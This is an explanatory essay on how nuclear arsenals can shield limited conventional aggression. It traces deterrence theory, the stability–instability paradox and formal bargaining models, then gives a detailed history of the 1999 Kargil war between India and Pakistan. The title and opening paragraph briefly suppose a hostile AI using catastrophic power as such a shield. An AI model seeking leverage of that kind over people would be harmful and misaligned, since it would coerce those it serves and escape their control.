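# Nuclear weapons as a shield for limited aggression, from Kargil to a hostile AI

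## Nuclear threats and the dispute over Kashmir

A state can use its nuclear arsenal as a nuclear shield for a limited, non-nuclear attack. It sends soldiers, or militants it supports, to take ground or do damage, and relies on the victim's fear of nuclear war to prevent full retaliation. The best-known case comes from Kashmir, where Pakistani soldiers seized mountain positions near the town of Kargil, on India's side of the dividing line, within a year of the nuclear tests that both countries carried out in May 1998. The same reasoning bears on Russia's war in Ukraine, North Korea's attacks on South Korea in 2010, and what a hostile AI would do with the power to cause a catastrophe.

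### Deterrence, compellence and faits accomplis

In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, the economist Thomas Schelling distinguished two kinds of threat. Deterrence is a threat meant to stop someone from doing something. During the Cold War, for example, the United States kept a garrison in West Berlin so that a Soviet attack on the city would bring America into the war. Compellence, Schelling's term, is a threat meant to make someone do something. In June 1945, President Truman told Charles de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left the Aosta Valley in northern Italy.

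Compellence is usually harder than deterrence. Someone who wants to deter can lay a minefield and wait indefinitely, leaving the other side to decide whether to start a fight. To compel, he has to move first, set a deadline, and often hurt the opponent until he complies. "Go back" is also a less clear demand than "stop where you are", because it does not specify how far. And the opponent needs some reason to believe that giving up one mile will not lead to a demand for the next.

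Nuclear weapons sharpen the contrast between deterring an action and forcing one. Schelling points out that a trip-wire can threaten damage far out of proportion to what it protects, because if the threat works, nobody sets it off. A man who threatens to throw a large bomb unless somebody moves is in a worse position, because nobody believes him until he throws it, and by then the damage is done. Nuclear powers have rarely won concessions by threatening to use their weapons.

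A state can take territory without first demanding it. In a fait accompli, it takes the territory all at once, leaving the victim to accept the loss or fight to undo it, as when Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in 2014. In salami tactics, it makes a series of gains, each too small to justify a major response, as when China extended its control in the South China Sea through successive patrols and construction projects. *Salami Tactics* (2021), an article that offers a formal model of the practice, dates the name to at least the late 1940s. Mátyás Rákosi, the Hungarian Communist leader, claimed to have beaten his domestic rivals by getting them to cut off pieces of their own party like slices of sausage. Schelling thought that children had invented the method. A child told not to go in the water will sit on the bank with his feet in it, then stand up, then wade, and no single step is serious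 enough to provoke a reprimand.

Taking the ground first reverses the two sides' positions. Before the seizure the defender only had to deter. Afterwards the attacker can dig in and wait, while the defender has to drive him out or compel him to leave, and so takes on the risk of starting a larger war. In the model the victim weighs the cost of retaliating against what retaliation would save. Write C for that cost, V for what the victim can expect to recover, allowing for the chance of failure, and F for the later losses it would prevent by resisting now. The victim should accept the fait accompli when

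C > V + F

and the attacker can work on each term. He can threaten to hit back if the victim retaliates, which raises C. He can fortify what he took, which lowers V because reversal becomes less likely, and he can insist that he wants nothing more, which lowers F. The attempt appeals to him most when the seizure itself is cheap and promises further gains. But the method wears out. Each new slice makes the promise to stop less believable, and a victim who expects many more has good reason to fight over a small one. The Korean War, Schelling suggests, may have begun as an incident that its planners hoped would fall below the level at which America would respond.

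Seizures of this kind are common. The political scientist Dan Altman counted 112 between 1918 and 2016, according to The National Interest's *Wanna Conquer Some Territory?* (2018). *Salami Tactics* cites his finding that, since the First World War, states have gained territory by fait accompli about nine times as often as by threats. Large conquests have become rarer since 1945, while small seizures have persisted, according to the Dickey Center's *Dan Altman* (2026), a notice of his book *Taking Territory*. Because the count begins decades before nuclear weapons existed, it does not show how having them affects such seizures.

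### What an arsenal could add

One answer is that it raises C. Schelling illustrates this with a chemist in Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent* who supplies explosives to anarchists in London. The police know who he is but leave him alone, because he carries nitroglycerin in his coat and keeps his hand on a ball that would set it off, killing himself and everyone near him. He makes no demands of the police. The explosive makes arresting him so dangerous that he can continue his trade, and he is clear that his safety depends on the police believing he would set it off.

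A state might want nuclear weapons for the same purpose. It can make a deterrent threat, such as "do not invade us", which the victim may find easier to believe than a threat backing a demand for a province. But the state can also use the deterrent threat offensively, by attacking on a small scale and then relying on the threat to limit the victim's response. Analysts disagree about why this should work, and in particular about the stability–instability paradox, the claim that lower-level conflict becomes safer as all-out nuclear war seems less likely.

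### Kashmir from partition to the insurgency

In August 1947 Britain divided its Indian empire into India, with a Hindu majority, and Pakistan, which its founders intended as a homeland for South Asia's Muslims. Jammu and Kashmir, a princely state with a Muslim majority and a Hindu maharaja, lay between them. Tribal fighters from Pakistan entered it in October, the maharaja signed his state over to India, and the two new countries went to war. The fighting stopped on 1 January 1949, with about a third of the state under Pakistani control. Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister, had promised to let the population vote on the accession once conditions were normal. India has never held the vote, and Pakistan regards the accession as illegal.

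The dispute has lasted partly because each state ties Kashmir to its founding idea. Sumit Ganguly explains in *Nuclear Stability in South Asia* that India sees keeping a Muslim-majority state as proof that it is secular, while Pakistanis see their national identity as incomplete without Kashmir. Kapur (2005), in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace*, mentions more practical stakes, including Kashmir's water, its strategic access to both countries, and India's worry that other minorities would follow if one territory left on religious grounds.

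Pakistan tried again to take Kashmir by force in 1965. India responded by sending its army across the international border towards the Pakistani city of Lahore, and the war ended in a stalemate. In 1971, India intervened in an uprising in East Pakistan, the half of the country on the far side of India, and East Pakistan became independent as Bangladesh. Kapur (2008), in *Ten Years of Instability in a Nuclear South Asia*, treats Pakistan's defeat in that war as the turning point. It taught Pakistan's leaders that another war with India might end in catastrophe, and they did not challenge India for control of Kashmir for well over a decade.

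At Simla in July 1972, India and Pakistan agreed to call their ceasefire line in Kashmir the Line of Control. It runs for roughly 750 kilometres and, apart from minor details, follows the line of 1949. Each side promised to respect it without giving up its claims. The line stops short of the Siachen Glacier in the far north, which Indian troops occupied in 1984. Kapur judges that they probably did not break the letter of the 1972 agreement, though they took ground that both countries claimed. India has held the glacier ever since. Neither country had a usable nuclear arsenal in 1984, so a successful fait accompli in Kashmir did not require one.

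An insurgency with local origins broke out in Indian-held Kashmir in 1989. Indian governments had arrested elected politicians, rigged elections and eroded the state's autonomy. Ganguly adds that schooling and mass media were making Kashmiris more politically active at the same time. Pakistan soon joined in. Its government has said that it gave the rebels only moral and political support, but Kapur describes a programme that trained and armed them and helped them cross the Line of Control, in order to "bleed" India until it negotiated. Political scientists call such violence, which falls short of open war between armies, sub-conventional conflict.

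### A weaker state that wants change

Pakistan is the revisionist state in this rivalry, meaning it wants to change the existing division of territory. India is broadly a status quo state, despite Siachen. Kapur reports that India would accept the Line of Control as a permanent border, which Pakistani leaders reject.

India is also much stronger than Pakistan. In the early 2000s it had about 1,173,000 active-duty military personnel to Pakistan's 550,000, 744 combat aircraft to 374, and about 3,900 main battle tanks to 2,300. Its defence budget was more than five times as large.

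These totals overstate what India could do in the first days of a war. India spreads its forces widely in peacetime, and near the border the two armies are roughly equal. Pakistan might briefly have the larger force there. Kapur estimates that India could have about 25 divisions against Pakistan's 21 after three weeks, and 28 against 21 after six. That would be enough to hold the Pakistani army in the north while Indian tanks drove into southern Punjab, and over some months to win the war outright.

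Paul (2006), in *Why has the India-Pakistan Rivalry Been so Enduring?*, calls this a "truncated" asymmetry, meaning that India's overall superiority shrinks where the two states fight. He attributes this to the mountainous terrain and to Pakistan's tactics, great-power support and, since the late 1980s, nuclear capability. He also cites Paul Huth's study of 129 territorial disputes between 1950 and 1990, which found that very weak and very strong challengers were less likely to escalate than those closer to parity with their opponents. Pakistan belongs to the group more likely to escalate because it is closer to parity with India locally.

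Pakistan could start a small war over Kashmir but was likely to lose a long one, so it had an obvious use for a weapon that could stop a small war from growing. According to *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, a paper on India's approach to these crises, Indian leaders have understood that Pakistan could use the bomb as an "equaliser" to try to reverse a defeat that threatened the state's existence.

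### From undeclared capability to the tests of 1998

India exploded a single nuclear device in 1974 and described it as peaceful. By the late 1980s, according to Kapur, neither India nor Pakistan had finished weapons, but each could probably have produced them if it had to. Scholars call this ambiguous position opaque.

Two crises occurred around this time. In 1987 India held Brasstacks, the largest military exercise in its history, in the desert of Rajasthan, partly to warn Pakistan against helping Sikh insurgents in the Indian state of Punjab. Pakistan kept some units in forward positions after its own exercises, and Indian intelligence lost track of a Pakistani armoured formation. Some scholars claim that Pakistan made a veiled nuclear threat towards the end of the crisis. Ganguly, who reports the claim, attributes the settlement to the American and Soviet ambassadors' meetings with officials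 in the two capitals. In the spring of 1990, as the insurgency in Kashmir spread, Pakistan's prime minister, Benazir Bhutto, promised a "thousand-year war" and India deployed as many as 200,000 troops and paramilitaries in Kashmir. Most of the tanks on both sides stayed in their peacetime positions, and no war followed.

Bhutto told Kapur in 2004 that she doubted Pakistan had developed its nuclear capability with Kashmir in mind, but that it soon proved useful there. She said Pakistan could support a low-level insurgency because India would not dare to answer with a conventional war that "could turn nuclear". A politician's recollection some fifteen years after the event is imperfect evidence, but a 2001 book by Ganguly, which Kapur quotes, supports it. Ganguly accepted that Pakistan's emerging capability emboldened its army to aid the rebels, a point he might have resisted because he believes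 that nuclear weapons have made full-scale war in South Asia less likely.

Other things changed at the same time, so the timing alone cannot separate their effects from those of Pakistan's nuclear capability. The uprising gave Pakistan an opportunity it had lacked since 1971. The Afghan war against the Soviet Union had shown how to run a campaign through irregular fighters, and with the Cold War ending, Pakistani leaders hoped foreign governments would give more attention to Kashmir. Kapur lists all of these factors and rates the nuclear capability as equally important.

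The ambiguity ended in May 1998, when India carried out five nuclear tests on the 11th and 13th and Pakistan announced six of its own late in the month. The United States and other governments imposed sanctions and pressed both countries to give up their weapons, without success. Yusuf notes in *Brokering Peace in Nuclear Environments* that the two were fighting in Kashmir within a year.

### Three claims

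People who say that nuclear weapons shielded an attack may mean any of three things, and each needs its own evidence.

- **The arsenal encouraged the attack.** The attacker's leaders went ahead, or went further, because they had nuclear weapons. A motive for attacking is no proof of this, since Pakistan fought for Kashmir in 1947 and 1965 without them.
- **The arsenal restrained the reply.** The victim did less than it would otherwise have done, and did so out of fear of nuclear war. Restraint can have other sources. Ganguly himself observes that India and Pakistan limited their earlier wars too, because they were short of firepower and because senior officers kept to informal agreements against excessive force.
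- **The attacker kept what it took.** This can fail even when the claim about restraint holds, because a defender may leave the attacker's own territory alone and still retake every position it has lost.

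## How an arsenal could protect a limited attack

The idea that nuclear weapons might make small wars more likely dates from the first years of the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 the British military writer B. H. Liddell Hart argued that the bomb would encourage limited war and local aggression to the extent that it made full-scale war less likely. Krepon's *The Stability-Instability Paradox, Misperception, and Escalation Control in South Asia* (2004) describes this view as widely held at the time.

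The same year, the Eisenhower administration announced a policy of massive retaliation, threatening the Soviet Union with nuclear attack even for a non-nuclear invasion of Western Europe. The policy was meant partly to discourage the sort of adventure Liddell Hart had in mind. But the Soviet Union could retaliate too, so it had reason to think the Americans were bluffing. The political scientist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the Soviets still had "a range of minor ventures" open to them, even though some chance of retaliation remained.

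### Snyder's paradox

Snyder gave the fuller argument in a 1965 essay, "The Balance of Power and the Balance of Terror". He used "balance of terror" to mean the nuclear balance and "balance of power" to mean mainly the conventional one. His argument, the original form of the stability–instability paradox, was that the more stable the nuclear balance became, the less stable the conventional balance would be.

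Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* sets out the reasoning for two sides that each have a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Neither side can disarm the other, and whichever uses nuclear weapons against the other's homeland can expect the same in return. Threatening to answer a conventional invasion with nuclear weapons therefore amounts to threatening suicide, and the other side stops believing it. Conventional war then looks much as it would without nuclear weapons, so the side with the stronger army can start one and expect to win.

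Snyder was thinking of Europe, where the Soviet Union seemed to have that army. By one estimate that Kapur cites, NATO had fewer than 25 effective divisions in 1955, against about 30 Soviet divisions in Eastern Europe and another 60 to 70 in the western Soviet Union. Later studies questioned how large the Soviet advantage was, but Western planners believed in it. They feared that Moscow would seize part of Western Europe, confident that no American president would risk the destruction of American cities to get it back. Nikita Khrushchev used this argument when he threatened West Berlin between 1958 and 1962.

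The United States tried to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe by raising the risk that it would lead to nuclear war. It kept troops in Europe as a trip-wire and put short-range nuclear weapons there that its forces would have to use or lose to an invader. It also planned limited nuclear strikes that would leave most Soviet targets intact but under threat, which made using nuclear weapons first less obviously suicidal. The Soviet Union never invaded, which Kapur takes as a sign that the measures worked. This is weak evidence, because Moscow may never have meant to invade, and Kapur himself makes no firm claim about Soviet intentions.

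The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1984 that the more firmly a military balance rules out total nuclear war, the less it does to prevent smaller conflicts. Writers on India and Pakistan often quote this restatement of the paradox. It doesn't specify which side has the stronger army, although that matters a great deal in South Asia.

### Kapur's escalation-risk version

Kapur noticed that scholars who applied the paradox to India and Pakistan used the same name for it but disagreed about the mechanism. Kenneth Waltz, who thought that nuclear weapons kept the peace between their owners, wrote that small wars become possible because big ones are impossible. In his account, the attacker feels safe because nuclear war will not happen. Ganguly attributed the same violence to a fear of nuclear escalation, so in his account the attacker feels safe because nuclear war might happen.

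Kapur argues that only the fear of nuclear escalation can explain why a weaker state would attack a stronger one. If India and Pakistan were both sure that a conventional war would stay conventional, India could answer any incursion with its whole army and, given time, win. A very stable nuclear balance should therefore make Pakistan cautious.

In Kapur's own explanation, the escalation-risk version, the weaker state attacks on a small scale, with guerrillas or with regular troops who do not cross an official border in force. An attack of that size is unlikely to start a nuclear war immediately. But a full-scale reply could threaten the weaker state with catastrophic defeat, and a government in that position might use nuclear weapons, so the stronger state holds back. Kapur borrows Schelling's phrase and says the stronger state has the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

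Outside governments that would otherwise ignore a fight over mountain villages may also try to mediate if they think it could end in a nuclear exchange. The weaker state hopes they will get it a better settlement than it could win alone.

The risk of nuclear war must not be too high, though, because if even a small incursion would probably lead to one, the attacker would be as frightened as the victim. Kapur's version works only if the risk is low while the fighting stays small and becomes serious if the fighting grows.

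Pakistani officials have described their thinking in similar terms. Jalil Jilani, then the foreign ministry's director general for South Asia, told Kapur in 2004 that a conventional conflict could always "get out of hand". He said this risk had deterred India and given other countries a stake in peace. Benazir Bhutto recalled the hope that a low-level uprising would bring Kashmir back to the world's attention. The interviews are good evidence of what Pakistani leaders believed, or wanted others to think they believed, but weaker evidence that India held back for the reason Jilani gave.

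The hope for mediation is the weaker part of the argument. Outsiders who fear a nuclear war want the fighting to stop, and pressing the attacker to leave may be the quickest way to stop it. India also rejects third-party involvement in Kashmir, although an Indian analyst quoted in *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* thinks India and Pakistan may need an outside power to help them out of a crisis without losing face.

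### Which state attacks, and how the victim responds

The two mechanisms lead to different expectations about who will attack and what will happen next.

| | Snyder's mechanism | Escalation-risk version |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a full conventional war turns nuclear | Very small | Serious |
| State with most reason to attack | A revisionist with the stronger army | A revisionist with the weaker army |
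| Size of the attack | As large as the attacker's army allows | Small enough to avoid immediate nuclear use |
| Victim's reply | All the conventional force it needs | Less than its full conventional force |
| Effect of making nuclear war less likely | More conventional attacks | Fewer, because the attacker loses its protection |

In South Asia the weaker state has done most of the attacking across the dividing line, and the stronger state has usually limited its response. Both facts fit Kapur's version better than Snyder's, but they are not conclusive. A victim may limit its response for other reasons, and scholars still dispute which version the fighting at Kargil supports.

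The bottom row matters in practice. If Snyder's mechanism is at work, anything that makes nuclear war between India and Pakistan less likely, such as a hotline or a safer system of command, could encourage more conventional fighting. In Kapur's version, the same measures would make Pakistan more careful, and the two governments could try to prevent both nuclear and conventional war without one effort undermining the other.

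Kapur and Kurita disagree partly because they define "stability" differently. Kapur means that a conventional war is unlikely to turn nuclear. Kurita means that neither side gains by striking first with nuclear weapons or by building more of them. Two states can be stable in Kurita's sense but not in Kapur's. If neither can destroy the other's arsenal, neither has a reason to strike first in a panic, but one that is losing a conventional war might still use a nuclear weapon to stop an invasion. So Kurita concludes that stability gives weaker revisionist states room to attack, while Kapur blames instability, though they are describing much the same situation. Kurita also expects the problem to reinforce itself, as both rivals look for new ways to use limited force and so raise the nuclear risk.

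Each mechanism may hold in some crises and fail in others. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) sorts crises by whether either side has a reason to use nuclear weapons first and whether leaders can control escalation. When neither side has such a reason and leaders have control, nuclear weapons matter less and the balance of conventional forces decides the outcome. The article's example is the 2017 standoff between India and China at Doklam in the Himalayas. When leaders could lose control, as in the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the outcome depends more on which side is willing to run the greater risk.

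A weak attacker should therefore prefer a crisis like Cuba to one like Doklam. It can make a crisis more like Cuba by planning openly to use nuclear weapons first, or by leaving the other side unsure how firmly the attacker controls them.

### Trading force against risk

Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, built a model of brinkmanship in which the size of the two states' armies matters. It hardly matters in standard accounts, where the states compete by raising the risk of nuclear war until one gives in. In Powell's model, a challenger decides how much force to commit. More force improves its chance of winning but also increases the chance that the war turns nuclear, so the challenger has a reason to use less than it could. It commits least when the defender is likely to have greater resolve, meaning more willingness to run risks for what is at stake.

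The outcome then depends on how much nuclear risk each addition of force creates. If it creates a lot, which Powell calls a less stable balance, large attacks become too dangerous and smaller ones more attractive. He finds that conflict is then less likely at high levels of violence and more likely at low ones. This partly reconciles the two versions of the paradox. The invasion that worried Western planners would have needed a stable balance, in which the Soviet Union could add divisions without adding much nuclear risk. A small seizure is possible even under an unstable balance, because the attacker uses too little force to create much risk.

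Schram (2025), in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, looks at the defender's side. In his model neither state would deliberately start a nuclear war over the territory, but a conventional war could become nuclear by accident or through loss of control. After a challenge, the defender fights only if its chance of winning is at least

1 − αv / (c + nN)

Here v is the value of the territory to the defender, c is its losses from fighting per unit of time, and N is what it would lose in a nuclear war. The rate at which a war tends to turn nuclear is n, and α scales how quickly the war would otherwise end. If n or N rises, the expression rises, and the defender needs better odds before it will fight. A defender without those odds accepts the fait accompli, so the risk of nuclear war shields the attacker.

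The challenger faces the same risk, and Schram finds that it can help either side. A higher nuclear risk is more likely to discourage the attack when both states value the territory highly, and more likely to discourage the defence when both value it only a little. An arsenal should therefore be more useful for taking a remote ridge than for taking a province that both states consider vital.

Schram and Powell disagree about how a defender that fears nuclear escalation would fight. In Powell's model, more force always brings more nuclear risk, so the defender has reason to hold back. Schram points out that risk also grows with time. Evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer, which leaves more time for a false alarm, a commander who exceeds his orders, or a strike on the systems that control nuclear weapons. A quick, overwhelming response may therefore be safer than a restrained one that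 prolongs the fighting.

Schram's main example is Hungary in 1956. The Eisenhower administration had talked of rolling back Soviet influence in Eastern Europe, and a long revolt might have drawn the West in. The Soviet Union sent in 30,000 troops and crushed the revolution in eight days. Fear of a drawn-out crisis plausibly explains why it used so much force, though Soviet leaders also worried that the revolt would spread. Schram's result depends on the assumption that striking hard and fast does not itself increase the nuclear risk, and he leaves models without that assumption to later research.

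### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows why the size of the risk matters so much. An attacker seizes land that the defender values at 5. The defender would lose 2 by fighting to retake it, and 1,000 in a nuclear war. For simplicity, the defender is sure to get the land back if it fights and the war stays conventional.

The defender could widen the war by invading the attacker's own territory. If that carries a 1% risk of nuclear war, the expected nuclear loss is 10, and on balance the defender expects to lose 7:

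5 − 2 − 10 = −7

It could also fight only for the ground it has lost. If that carries a 0.1% risk, the expected nuclear loss is 1, and the defender comes out ahead by 2:

5 − 2 − 1 = +2

The defender retakes the land but leaves the attacker's territory alone. The attacker's arsenal has limited the defender's response, but the attacker has not kept what it took.

Now suppose the attacker seizes nothing and demands the same land under threat of nuclear attack. The defender thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the attacker means it. The defender's expected loss is 1 from refusing and 5 from giving in, so the defender refuses.

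Fighting for the lost ground is worthwhile only if the nuclear risk is below 0.3%, and refusing the demand is worthwhile only if it is below 0.5%. At 0.4%, the defender would refuse to hand over the land on demand but would not fight to recover it once it had been seized. The thresholds differ because a defender that still holds its land does not have to fight a battle to recover it. Seizing the land first therefore gives the attacker a small advantage, even when the nuclear risks are equal.

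A larger advantage would have to come from differences between the risks, and there are reasons to expect some. According to The Caravan's *Foggy Slope to Armageddon*, Pakistan reserves the right to use nuclear weapons first if India comes close to any of four thresholds: conquering a significant part of Pakistan's territory, inflicting significant losses on its armed forces, choking off its economy or destabilising it politically. A battle for a few positions on India's own side of the line is far from most of these, while an invasion could approach all four. A wider war would also give both armies more chances to hit an airfield or command post that the other side needed for its nuclear forces.

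If the defender refuses a demand, the attacker is as safe as before, with its territory and army intact. To carry out its threat, it would have to start a nuclear war deliberately over land it never held, which would be close to suicide if the defender can retaliate. *Standoffs*, a book chapter on nuclear weapons in crisis bargaining, concludes on broader grounds that nuclear weapons are poor tools for coercion, partly because they are of limited use for conquest.

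Nobody can measure whether a real risk is 1% or 0.1%. Leaders' beliefs about the risk are what count, as Kapur notes, and those beliefs can change during a crisis. The attacker has an incentive to make a wider war look more dangerous than it is. *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow* quotes the view that India and Pakistan do this mostly through talk, without raising the alert level of their forces.

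### What a shield needs

These arguments imply four conditions. An attacker that does not meet all four may still attack, but it has less reason to expect its arsenal to protect it.

- The victim must know about the arsenal and be unable to destroy it first. A small and vulnerable arsenal can be frightening in its own way, because its owner may feel pressure to use the weapons before losing them. But that vulnerability may also tempt a stronger victim to strike first. Krepon thinks the early years of a nuclear rivalry are the most dangerous for this sort of reason, since neither side knows much about the other's weapons and both may assume the worst.

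- The attacker must be able to hold what it takes by conventional means. In the worked example, the defender recovered the land because a local battle cost it only 2. If the attacker had dug in so well that the battle cost more than 4, the defender would have done better to accept the loss. The nuclear risk of the local battle could have stayed at 0.1%.

- The victim must have much more to lose in a nuclear war than it has lost in the attack. If the defender in the example had valued the land at 15, it would have gained by widening the war despite the 1% risk. It would also have done so for land worth 5 if it expected a wider war to prevent further seizures worth more than 7.

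- Both sides must be able to recognise a limit that keeps the fighting small, such as a border or a ban on using aircraft across it. Without one, the attacker cannot be confident that a small attack will stay small. But a clear limit also helps the victim, because it shows how much force the victim can use without much danger of nuclear war. Below that limit, the stronger army still has the advantage.

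## Kargil, 1999

At Kargil, Pakistan attempted a fait accompli. Its soldiers, disguised as local militants, crossed the Line of Control and occupied mountain positions up to 12 kilometres inside Indian-held territory. India fought from May to July 1999 to retake them. Both sides used regular troops, so Pakistan's role is less in doubt than it is in attacks by militants.

### A plan the army had offered before

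Pakistan's army had been interested in the Kargil heights for about ten years. Benazir Bhutto told Kapur that the army brought her a similar plan in 1989 and again in 1996. Pakistani and Kashmiri fighters would occupy the peaks above Kargil and cut the supply lines to the Siachen Glacier, forcing India to leave the glacier, which it had seized in 1984. Bhutto said she rejected the plan. She thought that even if it succeeded militarily, Pakistan lacked the political and diplomatic resources to gain anything larger from it.

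The army carried out its version under its chief, General Pervez Musharraf, while Nawaz Sharif was prime minister. It is unclear how much of the plan Sharif understood. Bruce Riedel, who advised President Clinton on South Asia, wrote in a paper summarised in Dawn that Sharif seemed to want better relations with India, and that it was not clear who in Islamabad was giving the orders. Tellis, Fair and Medby (2001) studied the war for the US government in *Limited Conflicts Under the Nuclear Umbrella*, using press reports and interviews from India and Pakistan. They suspect that bad relations between the civilian government and the army, and the particular people in charge, help explain why nobody stopped the plan.

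Relations with India appeared to be improving. In February 1999 the Indian prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, went to Lahore to open a bus service between the two countries. He signed agreements with Sharif to reduce nuclear risks and publicly reaffirmed India's commitment to Pakistan's territorial integrity. India then lowered the alert level of its forces along the border and the Line of Control, according to Ganguly. Kapur dates the crossings to late 1998, while Tellis and colleagues think the operation probably began around the time of the Lahore visit.

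The force included groups from four infantry battalions and two companies of commandos. It took advantage of the Indian army's routine of watching this part of the line closely in summer and pulling back in winter. An official Indian inquiry, the Kargil Review Committee, later found serious gaps in the intelligence. According to Tellis and colleagues' summary of its report, the agencies assumed that the harsh terrain and the lack of any earlier incursion there ruled out an attack. India's foreign intelligence service also failed to correctly identify as many as five battalions of the Northern Light Infantry, the Pakistani force that supplied much of the operation's infantry.

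From the heights, the intruders could threaten the road from Srinagar, in the Kashmir valley, through Kargil to Leh, in Ladakh. The Indian military depended on this road to move between Kashmir and Ladakh and to supply its troops on Siachen.

Pakistan's government claimed that Kashmiri fighters had taken the peaks on their own. Musharraf still told Kapur in 2004 that the army became involved only after India counterattacked. Ganguly finds little or no evidence for this, and Jalil Jilani, the foreign ministry official, admitted to Kapur that soldiers had launched the incursion. Tellis and colleagues found that retired officers, diplomats and journalists who repeated the official story in newspapers usually dropped it in confidential interviews.

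### India retakes the heights

India learned of the intruders from two local residents who were part-time informants. On 5 May the army sent a patrol to the Kaksar area to check their report. The patrol clashed with Pakistani troops and disappeared.

The commander of the Indian brigade in the area ordered a wider search, which found at least 100 intruders. By mid-May he thought there might be 800, and by the end of the month the Indian military believed that significantly more than 800 had crossed. Ganguly reports these figures, all of which are Indian estimates. Pakistan was denying that its soldiers were there, so it could hardly publish its own. From the air, the Indians saw snowmobiles, artillery and large stocks of supplies, which local guerrillas were unlikely to have.

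The first Indian assaults went badly. Commanders did not know how many enemy troops they faced or exactly where those troops were, and their men had to attack uphill against prepared positions. Towards the end of May the cabinet's security committee agreed to send up to three more brigades and to use aircraft. India had not used its air force against Pakistan since the 1971 war. The air strikes began on 26 May, and pilots had orders not to cross the Line of Control.

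Air power helped less than India had hoped. The Pakistanis had shoulder-fired missiles and heavy machine guns, which were easy to hide in the terrain. India's main attack helicopters performed poorly at high altitude. Indian infantry attacked the Tololing heights, near Dras, up steep slopes in daylight. The first attacks failed, as did an early attempt on Tiger Hill. The army then relied more heavily on artillery to weaken each position before the infantry climbed.

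By early June India had retaken 21 positions. Between 14 and 16 June it captured two more, near Dras and Batalik, that overlooked the main supply route to Siachen, and on 20 June it regained control of the Batalik area. Kapur puts the two armies' combined dead at more than 1,000. Ganguly gives no total, but he classes Kargil as a war because it met the usual threshold of 1,000 battle deaths.

### Nuclear warnings

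On 31 May, five days after the first air strikes, Pakistan's foreign secretary, Shamshad Ahmad, told an interviewer, "We will not hesitate to use any weapon in our arsenal" to defend the country's territorial integrity. Most observers took this as a veiled nuclear threat. Indian officials disliked discussing such threats, but many admitted to Tellis and colleagues that Pakistan had made them. They cited official statements, activity at one or more Pakistani missile bases and the possible readying of several missile systems. Indian press reports suggested that India had readied nuclear forces of its own as a precaution.

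The purpose of the warnings is disputed. Some Indians, including the members of the Kargil Review Committee, suspected that Pakistan was exaggerating the danger to frighten other governments into mediating over Kashmir. Tellis and colleagues think this may be overstated. By their chronology, the warnings came only after India had moved large conventional forces, so Pakistan probably also wanted to discourage an attack across the international border. They admit that the public evidence does not settle the question.

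In the last stage of the war, the CIA's secret daily brief for 4 July described Pakistan as preparing its nuclear weapons "for deployment and possible use", according to Riedel, whom NDTV quotes. A report in Dawn, on a book for which Riedel was a source, said that the Pakistani military had prepared nuclear-tipped missiles in case India attacked.

Strobe Talbott, then the deputy secretary of state, also wrote about these reports. In a prologue to *American diplomacy and the 1999 Kargil Summit at Blair House*, published in a 2009 book edited by Lavoy, Riedel calls Talbott's version "entirely consistent" with his own. That adds only a little support, because both men worked for the same president and probably relied on the same intelligence. According to Talbott's account in Khaleej Times' *Back from nuclear brink*, Sharif denied having given any orders about nuclear weapons. He may have been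 telling the truth even if the army was moving missiles, since it is doubtful how much control he had over the army.

The CIA's warning reached Clinton after India had recaptured several of the most important positions, so it does not by itself explain why Indian forces stayed on their side of the Line of Control in May and June.

### Blair House

In late June, General Anthony Zinni, the head of US Central Command, visited Pakistan and bluntly told Sharif to end the operation. An American diplomat then assured India that Zinni had refused to link a withdrawal to the wider dispute over Kashmir.

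American records of Clinton's conversations, discussed in Open's *Kargil and Clinton*, indicate that Sharif requested their meeting on 4 July. Clinton had already told him that the United States would help only if Pakistan withdrew to the Line of Control, according to Firstpost.

The two men met at Blair House, the guest house across the street from the White House. Riedel, in *Remembering Sandy Berger and the day he saved the world*, describes Clinton gathering his national security team in the Oval Office early that morning. According to a book extract in ThePrint, the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, told Clinton that his aims that day were to get Pakistan's troops out and to help Sharif stay in power. Sharif had brought his family, which suggested that he was unsure of his position at home.

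Officials told reporters at a White House (1999) briefing that afternoon that the talks had lasted three hours. The talks began with about 40 minutes in small delegations. In Talbott's account in Outlook India's *Excerpts*, Clinton compared the situation to the Cuban Missile Crisis. He began to describe what would happen if even one bomb were used, and Sharif finished the sentence with "a catastrophe". Clinton then told Sharif that he had a statement ready for the evening news that blamed Pakistan alone for the crisis.

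Sharif offered to withdraw if India committed to settling the Kashmir dispute within a fixed time. Clinton replied that if he were India's prime minister he would never agree to that. After an hour and a half they took a break, and Clinton's aides prepared a friendlier statement. It borrowed some wording from a paper Sharif had brought, but the Americans wrote the most important sentence. Sharif signed an agreement to restore the Line of Control.

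Pakistani troops kept fighting for several days. In a televised speech on 12 July, Sharif called for a withdrawal, still maintaining that militants had seized the peaks on their own. The first group had left by 14 July, and the war was effectively over by mid-month. In October the army overthrew Sharif.

### Whether the arsenal encouraged the attack

Several Pakistanis in a position to know believed that nuclear weapons had emboldened their country. Jilani told Kapur that the 1998 tests had made Pakistan's leaders more willing to challenge India in Kashmir. He said that without a clear Pakistani nuclear capability "India wouldn't be restrained", but with one there would be no major war. Bhutto said the thinking behind the earlier plans was similar. India would need a conventional war to dislodge troops from the peaks, and the army was confident that Pakistan's nuclear capability made such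 a war impossible.

A senior civil servant privately accepted, in an interview with Tellis and colleagues, that the operation depended in important ways on the protection its newly acknowledged arsenal gave Pakistan. Tellis and colleagues call nuclear weapons the "critical permissive condition" for Kargil, meaning that Pakistan would not have contemplated it without them. Ganguly is more optimistic about nuclear weapons, but he and the political scientist Devin Hagerty also concluded that Pakistan probably would not have attempted Kargil without the bomb.

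This evidence has weaknesses. Jilani was a diplomat and Bhutto was out of office, so neither was describing their own decision. Musharraf, who commanded the army, continued to deny that it had started the operation. Pakistani officials also have a reason to praise the arsenal, because India is easier to deter if it believes that nuclear weapons worked last time. But Ganguly and Kapur agree on this point despite disagreeing about much else, which gives it some support.

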